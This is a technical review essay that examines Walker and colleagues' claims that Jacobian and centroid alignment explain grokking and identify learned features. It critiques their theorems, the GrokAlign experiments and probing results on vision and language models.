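Walker and colleagues tracked centroids through training and found that, in several networks, the centroids at training inputs turned towards those inputs as test performance improved. In 2025 they concluded that aligned Jacobians cause grokking, the rise of test accuracy or robustness long after training accuracy has saturated. Their ICML paper, *Jacobian Alignment Explains Grokking and Centroid Alignment Identifies It*, bases this conclusion on two theorems about Jacobians and a training method derived from them.

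### Two kinds of alignment

A network is normal-aligned (the 2025 paper says Jacobian-aligned) at an input x if every row of its Jacobian at x is a multiple of x. Within the region of x, only movement along x then changes the output. A network is centroid-aligned at x if the sum of these rows is a multiple of x.

Normal alignment implies centroid alignment, because the rows c₁x, c₂x, … sum to (c₁ + c₂ + …)x. The converse is false, because the parts of the rows that are not parallel to x can cancel in the sum. For example, the rows x + u and x − u add up to 2x for any vector u. With a single output there is only one row, so the two conditions are the same.

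In practice alignment is a matter of degree, and the usual measure for centroids is the cosine of the angle between x and μ(x). For example, the three-unit network with output weights (1, 1, −2) has centroid (1, 1) in the triangle, so the cosine is 1 at (0.3, 0.3) and 0.98 at (0.2, 0.3). At (2, −0.5) the centroid is (−1, −2) and the cosine is −0.22. For whole Jacobians, Walker and colleagues use the absolute cosine between x and the input direction that the Jacobian amplifies most, averaged over the training set.

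### Why a small Jacobian lines up with its input

Take one training input x and a network without biases, so that f(x) = Jx. Split each row of J into a multiple of x and a remainder perpendicular to x:

row c = a꜀x + u꜀, with u꜀·x = 0

Output c is then a꜀‖x‖², which does not depend on u꜀, while the squared length of the row is a꜀²‖x‖² + ‖u꜀‖². For example, at x = (2,1) the row (1,1) splits into 0.6·(2,1) and the remainder (−0.2, 0.4). The output is 3 and the squared length is 2. Dropping the remainder reduces the squared length to 1.8 and leaves the output at 3.

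Now suppose that training minimises the loss while keeping the squared size of J, the sum of the squares of all its entries, below some bound α. Remainders add to this sum without changing the outputs. Removing them leaves room for larger coefficients a꜀, which would bring the outputs closer to what the loss favours. The best Jacobian therefore has no remainders, and every row is a multiple of x.

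This argument holds only when the bound on the Jacobian restricts the solution. With cross-entropy it always does, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. With squared error and a target of 1 for the correct class, a Jacobian of size 1/‖x‖ already fits exactly, so if the bound allows a larger one, many Jacobians with remainders fit just as well. The proof in the 2025 paper does not cover this case, and its solution has output √α‖x‖, which overshoots the target when the bound is loose. A penalty on the size of J avoids the problem, because removing a remainder lowers the penalty without changing the loss.

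The 2025 theorem assumes that the intercept b is zero. The 2026 version treats b as the weights on an extra input that always equals 1, and bounds J and b together. At the optimum, J then has rows c꜀x and b has entries c꜀.

The coefficients depend on the loss. With squared error, only the correct class has a nonzero row, so the centroid is a positive multiple of x. With cross-entropy, the wrong classes' rows are negative multiples of x that cancel the correct class's row, giving the zero centroid mentioned earlier, which has no direction. Walker and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, and report that centroids of the later layers of two ResNets, computed from a hidden layer to the output, align with their inputs. But at the theorem's optimum those centroids would also be zero, unless the earlier layers happened to cancel them. An aligned centroid in a softmax classifier therefore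 reflects leftover variation in the mean logit, which has no effect on the predictions.

### Sparse data, and a network that only memorises

The theorem optimises the Jacobian separately at each training input. A real network has one set of weights for all its regions, so it may not be able to reach all of these optima at once. For example, two training inputs in the same region share a Jacobian, and its rows cannot be parallel to both inputs unless the inputs are parallel or the Jacobian is zero.

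Walker and colleagues call a dataset sparse, relative to a class of classifiers, if the class contains normal-aligned classifiers whose loss at each training input can change independently of their loss at the other inputs. Modular addition is their example of a task where no amount of data would form a continuous surface.

They also construct a normal-aligned network for any set of distinct inputs of length 1. It has one hidden unit per training input xᵢ, with weights xᵢ and bias −(1 + mᵢ)/2, where mᵢ is the largest inner product between xᵢ and another training input. Unit i is on at xᵢ and off at every other training input. Its value at xᵢ is (1 − mᵢ)/2, which the output weights scale to match the label.

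For two inputs in the plane at an angle of 60 degrees, m is 0.5 and each unit has the value 0.25 at its own input, so an output weight of 4 is needed to produce 1. At an angle of 10 degrees, the output weight has to be about 132. Denser data therefore require a larger weight norm for this solution. Since the solution exists for any finite training set, sparsity in the formal sense excludes very little for networks that are wide enough, and it is more useful to think of sparsity in terms of the weight norm required.

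The construction also shows that normal alignment on the training set does not guarantee generalisation. In the 60-degree example, the network fits its training data and is perfectly aligned there, but each unit is on only for inputs of length 1 within about 41 degrees of its own training input. At a new input 50 degrees from one training input and 110 degrees from the other, both units are off and every class gets the same score, so the network cannot classify it.

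### How far away the decision boundary can be

The second theorem concerns robustness. Suppose a network has no intercept and its local affine map applies everywhere. Moving an input x by −x takes it to the origin, where all outputs tie, so the nearest decision boundary is at most ‖x‖ away. With one output and the row (1,1), the boundary is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 from the input (2,1). If the row is a multiple of (2,1), the distance is √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the maximum. The 2025 proof makes this argument for Jacobians of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of one vector.

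The 2026 theorem allows intercepts, but limits the ratio of the difference between two classes' intercepts to the difference between their rows. If this ratio is at most λ, the boundary is at most ‖x‖ + λ away. The limit rules out constant classifiers, which no perturbation can fool. The loss-minimising classifier's ratio is always 1/‖x‖, because the same coefficients appear in its rows and its intercept, so its boundary is ‖x‖ + 1/‖x‖ away. Walker and colleagues say this classifier attains the maximum, but it does so only when λ equals 1/‖x‖.

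Both theorems also depend on extending the local map far beyond its region. A perturbation as long as the input would normally cross many region boundaries, and the real decision boundary may lie much closer than that. The theorems are informative about real robustness only where the local map still approximates the network well at the relevant distances.

### What the cosine measures

For a network with one output and no biases, the cosine has an exact meaning. The output is x·μ, so the local decision boundary lies at distance |x·μ|/‖μ‖, and this equals ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine. In other words,

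|cosine| = (distance to the local decision boundary) / ‖x‖

A cosine of 0.1 means that moving the input by a tenth of its length in the worst direction reaches the boundary of the local map.

Biases break this relation. In the three-unit example, the input (2,1) has centroid (−1,−1) and cosine −0.95, so the relation would put the boundary 2.12 away. The output at (2,1) is −1, and the boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 2, is actually 0.71 away. The cosine also depends on the origin of input space. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from every input and adjusting the biases to compensate moves (0.2, 0.3) to (−0.3, −0.2) but leaves its centroid at (1,1). The cosine changes from 0.98 to −0.98, although the network's outputs stay the same.

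A different identity holds for classifiers without biases that fit squared-error targets of 1 and 0. Since x·μ is then 1 at every training input,

cosine = 1 / (‖x‖‖μ‖)

For an input of length 10, a centroid whose inner product with the input is 1 has a cosine of 0.05 if its length is 2, and a cosine of 1 if its length is 0.1. The cosine and the length therefore carry the same information here. With C outputs, the centroid's length is at most √C times the norm of the Jacobian, so anything that shrinks the Jacobian far enough while preserving the fit must raise the cosine. Walker and colleagues observe on the project's web page that the centroid's norm inhibits its alignment, which follows algebraically for networks of this type.

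### An earlier link between gradients and robustness

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) had already connected alignment with robustness in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They wanted to explain why networks trained to resist adversarial examples have saliency maps that look like the input image. They measured alignment as |x·g|/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the winning class's logit. This is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g.

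They prove that for networks without biases, the distance to the nearest boundary, computed from the local map, equals the alignment if g is the gradient of the difference between the top class's logit and its closest competitor's. Taking this difference cancels any shift common to all the logits, but the centroid does not. With biases, the distance can exceed the alignment by at most the size of the intercept difference divided by ‖g‖.

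To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet several times, varying the strength of a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They attacked 1,000 validation images per network. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness generally had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

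Across individual images, however, the correlation was visible only on MNIST, where images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary. Etmann and colleagues explain that the inner product x·g had a median of about zero in the ImageNet network, so the rise in median alignment only means that the values of x·g had spread further from zero in both directions. For about half of the ImageNet images, the gradient pointed away from the image. They attribute the difference between the datasets to how nonlinear the networks are.

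### GrokAlign: a penalty on the Jacobian

Walker and colleagues derive a method called GrokAlign from the minimum-norm theorem. It adds to the loss a coefficient λ times the squared size of the Jacobian J at the training inputs. To avoid computing the full Jacobian, they draw a random vector v with one entry per output and use ‖Jᵀv‖², which takes one backward pass and equals ‖J‖² on average.

They motivate the penalty with the perpendicular remainders. The output at x does not depend on them, so the ordinary loss has no gradient that would remove them. The output at a slightly displaced input x + ε does depend on them. A penalty on the squared change in the output, divided by the variance σ² of the displacement, becomes a penalty on ‖J‖² as σ shrinks.

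Penalties of this kind predate the theory. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), Ross and Doshi-Velez showed in 2018 that penalising input gradients improves both robustness and interpretability. GrokAlign adds the claim that these penalties work because of alignment, and the idea of using them to counter delayed generalisation.

A penalty could also apply only to the remainders and not to the part of each row along x. Etmann and colleagues proposed such a penalty for a single logit, and warned that any benefit might come from the gradient becoming smaller rather than from its direction. Walker and colleagues applied it to whole Jacobians on an MNIST network and found that it produced less alignment and less robustness than the plain penalty on ‖J‖².

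Gradient noise confounds that comparison. The direct penalty used random vectors in the 784-dimensional input space, while the best version of GrokAlign used random vectors in the ten-dimensional output space, which give a much less noisy gradient. The direct penalty could also use output vectors, by computing Jᵀv and removing its component along x. Walker and colleagues do not report that version, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from noise.

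### Robustness on XOR clusters and CIFAR-10

In the XOR task, an input has 40,000 coordinates. The first two are 1 or −1, and their product is the label. The other 39,998 are noise, each equal to 0.05 or −0.05 in the 2026 version. Walker and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 2,048 with squared error and weight decay, and measured its robustness as its accuracy after adding Gaussian noise to the last 39,998 coordinates. The network became robust late in training, and the centroid's alignment at a training input indicated when this happened. Training with GrokAlign at λ = 1 made the network robust much sooner.

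The theory does not fit this task well. A network can classify new inputs only by relying on the first two coordinates, which contribute 2 to an input's squared length, while the noise contributes 100. A centroid that uses only those two coordinates therefore has a cosine of 0.14 with its input, while a perfectly aligned centroid has 98 per cent of its squared length on noise. The aligned centroid is still the optimum under the minimum-norm theorem, because it needs a length of only 0.10 to produce an output of 1, against 0.71 for the centroid that uses the two informative coordinates. The penalty evidently helps on this task, but not by bringing the network to that optimum.

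Walker and colleagues compared two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with weight decay alone and one with GrokAlign added, and measured their robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks. With weight decay alone, centroid alignment stayed low and robustness declined as training went on. With GrokAlign, alignment and robustness both rose, and the Jacobians came close to rank one. The GrokAlign network's centroids, displayed as images, also looked more like the training photographs than the other network's did.

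### Timing the onset of generalisation

Most of the numerical evidence concerns how long test accuracy takes to pass a threshold. The 2025 paper used a standard MNIST set-up in which large initial weights delay generalisation, and counted the steps to 85 per cent test accuracy over ten initialisations. With cross-entropy, the baseline needed 7.56 times as many steps as GrokAlign and took 6.41 times as long according to the table, or 6.31 times according to the text. With squared error, the baseline needed 1.69 times as many steps and took 1.46 times as long.

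The 2026 paper covers five settings, again with ten random initialisations each. The table gives the mean number of epochs the network took to reach the test accuracy that defines success.

| Task | Network | Required test accuracy | Baseline | GrokAlign | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | two hidden layers of 200 units | 90% | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | three hidden layers of 196 units | 80% | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
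| MNIST, squared error | three hidden layers of 196 units | 80% | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Modular addition | one hidden layer of 256 units | 99% | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |
| XOR clusters | one hidden layer | 95%, also under noise | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |

In sparse parity, the label of a 40-bit string depends on the first three bits. All five differences are statistically significant in paired tests, and GrokAlign succeeded in every run. Grokfast, a rival method that amplifies certain components of the gradient, made no significant difference in four of the settings and was slightly slower than the baseline on MNIST with cross-entropy. OrthoGrad, the other rival method, modifies the gradients to prevent the network from lowering its loss in trivial ways. It cut the time needed on sparse parity to 242 epochs but never succeeded on modular addition or on MNIST with squared error.

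The largest of these gains are too big and too consistent to be chance, but their size depends on the experimental design. On MNIST with squared error, the speed-up was 1.7 times in one paper and 6.5 times in the other, which used a penalty coefficient 100 times as large and a lower threshold. Walker and colleagues tried several coefficients for GrokAlign in each setting but kept weight decay fixed, so the table does not show how much of the gain stronger weight decay would have achieved.

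*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026), a study of the optimiser Muon, found that timing the first crossing of a threshold rewards optimisers that cross it and then fall back. Requiring stability reversed the ranking of the study's own proposed variant. A twentyfold gain should hold under a stability requirement, but the smaller gains on modular addition and XOR might not.

### Where alignment and generalisation come apart

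In the 2025 experiments, GrokAlign did not make a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition generalise sooner. The network's centroid alignment changed along with its test accuracy, though less clearly than in the other networks. Such a transformer is known to solve this task with an algorithm based on Fourier components. Walker and colleagues suggest that GrokAlign's penalty works against this algorithm by pushing the network towards treating the task as classification. In support, they found that the embedding matrices, which turn numbers into vectors and back, did not develop the structure the algorithm needs. When they froze these matrices, GrokAlign did speed up generalisation.

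The modular addition entry in the 2026 table does not remove this exception, because that network is fully connected and has a quadratic activation function. It isn't piecewise affine either, so its centroids do not belong to regions. In a transformer, the cosine compares the centroid with an embedding that also changes during training, so the cosine can rise because the embedding turns towards the centroid.

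Data augmentation is a second awkward case. Walker and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 MNIST digits with random rotations, shifts and noise. The stronger the augmentation, the lower the normal alignment, even though they used GrokAlign. Augmentation usually improves generalisation, so lower alignment can accompany better performance on new data. Walker and colleagues attribute the lower alignment to augmented data being less sparse. This agrees with the theory, since the centroid of a region containing several versions of a digit cannot be parallel to all of them. But this explanation restricts the claim about grokking to sparse data, and there is no independent way to tell in advance how sparse a dataset is for a given network.

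The MNIST runs of 2025 contain a further exception. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, reached 85 per cent accuracy in 1.32 times fewer steps than the baseline with cross-entropy, although each step took longer. The cosines between its Jacobian rows and the training images ranged from −0.25 to 0.27, almost the same as the baseline's −0.25 to 0.28. With GrokAlign they ranged from −0.51 to 0.48. The baseline ended at 88.9 per cent test accuracy, so these networks generalised with weakly aligned Jacobians, and adversarial training reduced the number of steps needed with almost no change in alignment.

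Outside neural networks, greater alignment has accompanied greater robustness but not greater accuracy. Recursive feature machines are kernel methods that repeatedly re-estimate which input directions matter, initially assuming that all matter equally. Walker and colleagues compared this version with one that starts from the covariance of the data, using a large collection of tabular datasets. With the covariance start, normal alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the share of correctly classified test cases that an attack could flip fell from 71.6 to 68.3 per cent. Accuracy also fell, from 84.9 to 83.2 per cent.

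### Small Jacobians or aligned ones

GrokAlign penalises the size of the Jacobian, and the theorem predicts that alignment follows. The experiments therefore leave open whether networks generalise because their Jacobians align with the data or because their Jacobians are small, with alignment as a consequence.

In the only experiment that intervened both ways, Walker and colleagues manipulated the size of the Jacobians in the MNIST set-up, using the penalty to shrink them in one run and to keep their average size near 5 in another. Only the first network generalised. This is good evidence that large Jacobians prevent generalisation in that set-up, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of direction, because keeping the Jacobians large also kept the centroids from aligning.

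An explanation based on the Jacobian's size is plausible in this set-up. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by s multiplies its Jacobian by s to the power of the number of weight matrices. The 2026 MNIST network has four such matrices and initial weights four times the usual size, so its Jacobian starts at 4⁴ = 256 times its usual size. With the learning rate and weight decay of these runs, decay alone would shrink each weight by only about 15 per cent in 2,070 epochs. A penalty on the Jacobian reduces the excess directly.

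Work on the weight norm supports this reading. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a small fully connected network on modular addition and rescaled its weights after every step to hold their total norm at a chosen value. The network eventually generalised at every norm they tried, but the time it took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10 per cent increase. Across the range they tested, changing the norm altered this time about 19-fold, compared with about twofold for the learning rate. Rescaling the weights once and then leaving the norm free to change had almost no effect. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a different intervention, which sped up generalisation more when the norm was held lower.

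Two theories explain why the norm might matter. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that with a small weight decay λ, training first fits the data quickly and then, after a time of order 1/λ, drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data towards a smaller weight norm. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay in generalisation is the time weight decay needs to move the network from a memorising solution with a large norm to a structured one with a smaller norm.

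The weight norm is not a complete explanation either. Truong and colleagues themselves cite reports of networks that grokked on MNIST without weight decay while their norm was increasing, and they found that layer normalisation, which most transformers use, weakens the norm's control. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relation between the norm and delayed generalisation as unclear. Other accounts don't rely on the norm. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* attributes the delay to gradient descent learning at unequal speeds along different directions, and *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* attributes it to a reorganisation of the network's token representations. Both report that interventions based on their own explanation speed up generalisation, as do Walker and colleagues, so a speed-up is weak evidence for the theory that inspired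 the intervention.

The group that proposed GrokAlign made all the measurements of it, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. An experiment that added the penalty while holding the weight norm fixed, or changed the direction of the Jacobians while holding their size fixed, would be more informative than a repetition.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, provide a setting for another test. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 97, which normally groks when half of the sums are in the training set. They then split the data so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side, with 4,705 sums on one side and 4,704 on the other. The model, the optimiser and the size of the training set were the same as before, but over ten seeds with different splits, test accuracy stayed low. When they allowed more of the pairs to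 be separated, grokking gradually returned. Their explanation concerns the space of weights: the weights that fit the training data overlap too little with those that fit the test data. (This "misalignment" has nothing to do with centroids.)

The minimum-norm theorem applies in the same way to both splits, because its optimum at a training input depends only on that input, its label and the bound on the Jacobian, not on the other sums in the training set. If centroids aligned equally well under both splits, alignment could not be what makes a network generalise. If they aligned only under the random split, that would be the strongest evidence so far that the cosine tracks generalisation and not just the size of the Jacobian. Tian and colleagues checked several other proposed indicators of grokking on their split, and found that bursts of instability in the training loss and a weak version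 of the Fourier structure both appeared without generalisation. They did not measure Jacobians or centroids.

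## Centroids as a way to find learned features

Alignment compares one centroid with one input, but the centroids of many inputs can also be compared with each other. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, by Walker and colleagues, proposes that the features a network has learned, such as whether a photographed cat has whiskers, correspond to directions along which centroids line up. If this is right, the tools that researchers already use to look for features in a network's internal activity should work better on centroids.

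### Directions among activations

The proposal responds to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the outputs of its units. Two common tools build on that hypothesis. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them.

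*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. It distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

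A probe that predicts an image's colour from a layer's activations shows that the colour is still recoverable there, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representations to state whether it is about how a representation is formed or how it is used. They regard intervention as the test of use, which means changing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

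Walker and colleagues base their argument on the same distinction. They call a feature spurious if the network extracts it but doesn't use it, and argue that activation-based methods cannot tell spurious features from the ones the network uses.

### Why use should show in the centroids

In a ReLU network, the centroid of a layer, a block of layers or the whole network depends only on which ReLUs the input activates. Almost any two inputs have different activations, but they have different centroids only if the network applies different affine maps to them.

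Walker and colleagues support the link between features and activation patterns with a lemma. If a network gives two sets of inputs, such as pictures with and without whiskers, consistently different activation patterns, then in some layer a hyperplane separates the activations of the two sets. Their proof takes a unit that is on for every input in one set and off for every input in the other, and uses that unit's wall as the hyperplane.

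Such a unit may not exist. If the example layer had only units 1 and 2, the inputs (1,−1) and (−1,1) would have the patterns (1,0) and (0,1), and the inputs (−1,−1) and (1,1) would have the patterns (0,0) and (1,1). The two pairs share no pattern, but no straight line separates them in either the input or the output of the two units. The lemma holds only if "consistently different" means that a single unit's activation distinguishes the sets.

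Read that way, the lemma implies that a feature exists only if the activations are separable, which agrees with the linear representation hypothesis. It is therefore odd that Lee and colleagues list a 2025 version of the work, under the name "centroid affinity", as a counterexample to that hypothesis. Finding a feature as a direction among centroids does not show that the activations lack such a direction.

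A single affine map can give two groups of inputs different outputs without a wall between them. This is the larger gap in the argument, because Walker and colleagues say after the lemma that a network begins to use a difference between two groups only when walls move between them. For example, the tent network computes f(x) = x between 0 and 1, so a decision threshold at 0.5 puts the inputs 0.2 and 0.8 in different classes, even though they have the same pattern and centroid. In a purely linear classifier all inputs share one centroid, so this criterion would find no features in it, however well it classified.

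In 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* had already tried to read features from linear regions by clustering them. One of its three predictions was that region boundaries would reflect boundaries between meanings. One of the researchers behind the polytope lens explained that a cluster may have a single meaning at one level of description and still combine several features at a lower one. Directions among centroids could in principle separate those features.

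### Parallel walls and the distance between them

Walker and colleagues define a feature of a layer geometrically, as a collection of regions whose walls are nearly parallel, meaning that the cosine between the normals of any two walls is at least 1 − ε. They then follow the centroids through a sequence of adjacent regions. Each step from one centroid to the next is perpendicular to the wall it crosses, so all the steps point in nearly the same direction and the centroids lie close to one line. A step can stray sideways by at most √(2ε) times its length. With ε = 0.01, two walls can differ by about 8 degrees and the centroids can stray from the line by up to 14 per cent of the distance covered.

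The main text calls features and lines of centroids equivalent, but the proof shows only that parallel walls produce lines of centroids. The converse is true for adjacent cells of a single layer, as shown earlier. It can fail when the centroids come from scattered inputs, as they do when collected from real data. In the example layer, the regions (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) have the centroids (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), which lie on one line. But the walls between these regions are x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, and no two are parallel.

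Even parallel walls mark a boundary between two kinds of input only if they are close together. Otherwise they are separate bends in different places. The centroids don't show the spacing between walls, because it depends on the offsets. The table shows the hidden layer of the tent network, whose three units all have weight 1, for three choices of biases.

| Biases | Centroids | Offsets | Walls |
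|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0, −0.01, −0.02 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 3.98, 8.94 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 |
| 0, −100, −200 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, −196, −591 | 0, 100, 200 |

In the second row, the walls almost coincide, and the layer's summed output changes slope from 0 to 3 at practically one point. In the third row, the walls are far apart. Their study records only centroids, which do not distinguish these layers.

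For a component with several layers, the Jacobians of the earlier layers map the line of centroids back to the component's input space. Each region of the earlier layers has its own Jacobian, so one line in the later layer's input space becomes one line per region in the component's input space. If each of those regions contains at most one image, as Balestriero and colleagues found for the regions of whole networks, each line is only required to pass through one observed centroid. Some line passes through any given point, so the theorem then predicts no visible pattern, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

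### The edges of a star

The clearest example is the small ReLU network mentioned earlier, which has two inputs and one output and determines whether a point lies inside a star-shaped polygon. Walker and colleagues sampled points along the star's edges and plotted their centroids, which after training fell on separate lines. Before training, the centroids were laid out much like the sampled points. They moved during training, and the lines were recognisable before the centroids reached their final positions.

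The walls of the second hidden layer's units lay along the outer edges and divided the outside of the star into three sectors, and that layer's centroids clustered by sector. The third layer's walls traced the whole outline. Networks trained on a bowtie and on a Reuleaux shape gave similar results.

With a single output, though, the centroid is the gradient of that output, which is always perpendicular to the curve on which the output is constant. Where the network's decision boundary follows an edge of the star, the centroids for all points on that edge therefore lie along one line perpendicular to the edge, wherever the region boundaries are. A smooth classifier without regions would give the same lines if it had learned the same outline. Two parallel edges would share a line, because the direction does not depend on the edge's position. The plots confirm that the network learned the polygon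 and that its gradients are perpendicular to the edges, which would be true of any accurate classifier of this kind.

Two other results follow less directly from the geometry of a decision boundary. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Walker and colleagues projected the fourth-layer centroids for two kinds of texture onto their main axes of variation, and the two kinds separated into two directions. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they measured how many dimensions the centroids effectively span around points on a straight path from one digit to another. This number dropped more between a 3 and a 6 than between a 4 and a 9, which look more alike, while the same measurement on activations showed no such contrast. Each result rests on one or two pairs of classes.

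### Colour cues in clothing images

To test whether centroids ignore spurious features, Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with class, from random colours to colours that determined the class. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour from either the network's activations or its centroids.

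The probe on activations predicted the colour well even when colour was useless for the task, whereas the probe on centroids did so only to the extent that colour was informative. This supports half of the claim: colour is not linearly readable from the centroids when it doesn't help with the task.

The other half of the claim, that centroids represent colour when the network uses it, is less certain, because a probe can predict a correlated colour from the class alone. Suppose each picture gets the colour of its class with probability p and otherwise gets one of ten colours at random. A probe that recognises the class but has no information about colour then has an accuracy of p + (1 − p)/10, which is 10 per cent at p = 0, 55 per cent at p = 0.5 and 100 per cent at p = 1. Centroids that encoded only the type of garment would therefore produce the same rising curve. Testing the probe on pictures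 whose colour is independent of their class would distinguish the two explanations, and recolouring a picture to see whether the network's prediction changes would directly test whether the network uses colour.

### Dictionaries for two vision models

The centroid of a block of layers is a fixed function of the activations that enter the block, so a probe or autoencoder that receives centroids gets no information that the activations lack. For a block with one hidden ReLU layer, any linear function of the centroid is a weighted sum of the units' on/off states, so a linear probe on centroids is a particular nonlinear probe on activations. Gains over a linear probe on activations could therefore come from the nonlinearity alone. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that studies which try only linear methods cannot rule out better nonlinear ones.

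Walker and colleagues extracted activations and centroids from the last multi-layer perceptron block (the fully connected part of a transformer layer) of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They then trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations and the centroids. For DINOv2, they used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest entries of its code for each input. A linear classifier given only the codes classified new images more accurately with the centroid dictionary than with the activation dictionary. More of the centroid dictionary's entries also fired on new images.

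The second finding must reflect how evenly firing is spread over the dictionary's entries. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that the average firing rate in a TopK autoencoder is, by construction, about k divided by the dictionary's size, so the centroid dictionary cannot fire more often on average than another dictionary with the same k and size. Having fewer idle entries is an advantage, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such a measure describes how well an autoencoder uses its dictionary, and that identifying the entries with the model's own features takes further evaluation.

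Walker and colleagues also found the eight images whose firing patterns were most similar to that of a picture of a golf ball. All eight showed white golf balls with black text when they used the centroid dictionary, but some of the balls were orange when they used the activation dictionary. This is only one example, and there is no criterion that makes "white with black text" a truer feature of DINOv2 than "golf ball".

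For each direction in the DINOv2 dictionary, Walker and colleagues found the most similar direction in the DINOv3 dictionary by cosine similarity. The centroid dictionaries matched closely, but many directions in the activation dictionary had a best match of only about 0.4. Since DINOv3 refines what DINOv2 learned, Walker and colleagues take the poorly matched directions to be spurious features.

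However, these centroids are vectors in the models' hidden spaces, and the hidden coordinates of separately trained models need not correspond the way pixel coordinates do. Two dictionaries of identical features could therefore have low cosines, and shared features alone would not explain high ones. High cosines may instead come from something like a large component common to all centroids. Repeating the comparison with an untrained model in place of DINOv3 would show how high the cosines are without any shared features.

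*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also studies what a block does instead of what passes through it. It trains one autoencoder on the input of a multi-layer perceptron and one on its output, with a penalty that makes each input feature affect only a few output features. Each code has at most k active entries, so at most k² connections between the two codes are active for any input. The method shows which input features affect which output features, whereas the centroid sums all of these effects.

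### A neuron in GPT-2 and a truth probe in Llama

For language models, Walker and colleagues use the centroid to score single neurons. They silence or otherwise alter a neuron, measure how far the centroid moves relative to its length, and average the result over a small neighbourhood of the input. They test this on neuron 892 in the thirty-first layer of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. In 2023, Clement and Joseph had intervened on each neuron in turn and shown that this one is responsible for predicting the word "an".

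The prompt described someone picking fruit from an apple tree and stopped just before "an apple". Walker and colleagues sampled 256 points within a distance of 0.25 of the last token's representation. The known neuron ranked in the top 0.2% of the layer's 5,120 neurons, which leaves about ten candidates to examine by hand.

What the score measures for a single block follows from the centroid formula. The block's centroid is a sum over neurons, and silencing neuron k removes one term, whose length is

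|v̄ₖ| · ‖wₖ‖ · |slope of the activation function at the neuron's current value|

where wₖ holds the neuron's input weights and v̄ₖ is the sum of its output weights. The first two factors are fixed, and nothing in the expression refers to the word "an". A neuron ranks high if its weights are large, its output weights do not cancel, and it is active. This also explains why the neuron's rank barely changed when Walker and colleagues varied the size of the neighbourhood, since small movements affect only the slope and the common divisor. Their one example, with an answer known in advance, does not show how high neuron 892 would rank on a prompt that does not call for "an". If it ranked nearly as high there, the score would be picking out neurons with large weights.

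Walker and colleagues compared centroids with activations in probing for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They used mass-mean probes, which take the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. They built the probes at the twelfth layer from a dataset unrelated to facts, which separates words the model considers likely in a text from words it considers unlikely. When tested on several datasets of true and false statements, the probes built from centroids transferred better than those built from activations.

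Walker and colleagues conclude that the centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement rather than the concept of truth. A simpler reading is that both kinds of dataset involve plausibility. A language model usually finds true statements more likely than false ones, so a better detector of likely text will also be better at separating true statements from false ones. Testing on statements that are false but widely believed would distinguish the two readings.

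This use of centroids also had by far the largest slowdown. Extracting them took about five times as long as extracting activations, whereas the MNIST experiment on effective dimensions took only 14 per cent longer with centroids. The paper's appendix describes the extra time on Llama as minor compared with the time for loading the model and saving its activations, but a fivefold slowdown matters more when someone needs centroids for millions of tokens, as in training a large sparse autoencoder.

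### Centroids as saliency maps

When the component is a whole image classifier, the centroid has one entry per pixel and can serve as a saliency map. Walker and colleagues found that centroids for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, resembled the input photograph but were quite noisy. Averaging the centroids of many slightly perturbed copies of the photograph gave a much clearer picture, which they call the local centroid. The local centroid was clearer still in a version of the network trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits earlier work by Etmann and colleagues linking robustness to saliency maps that look like the input.

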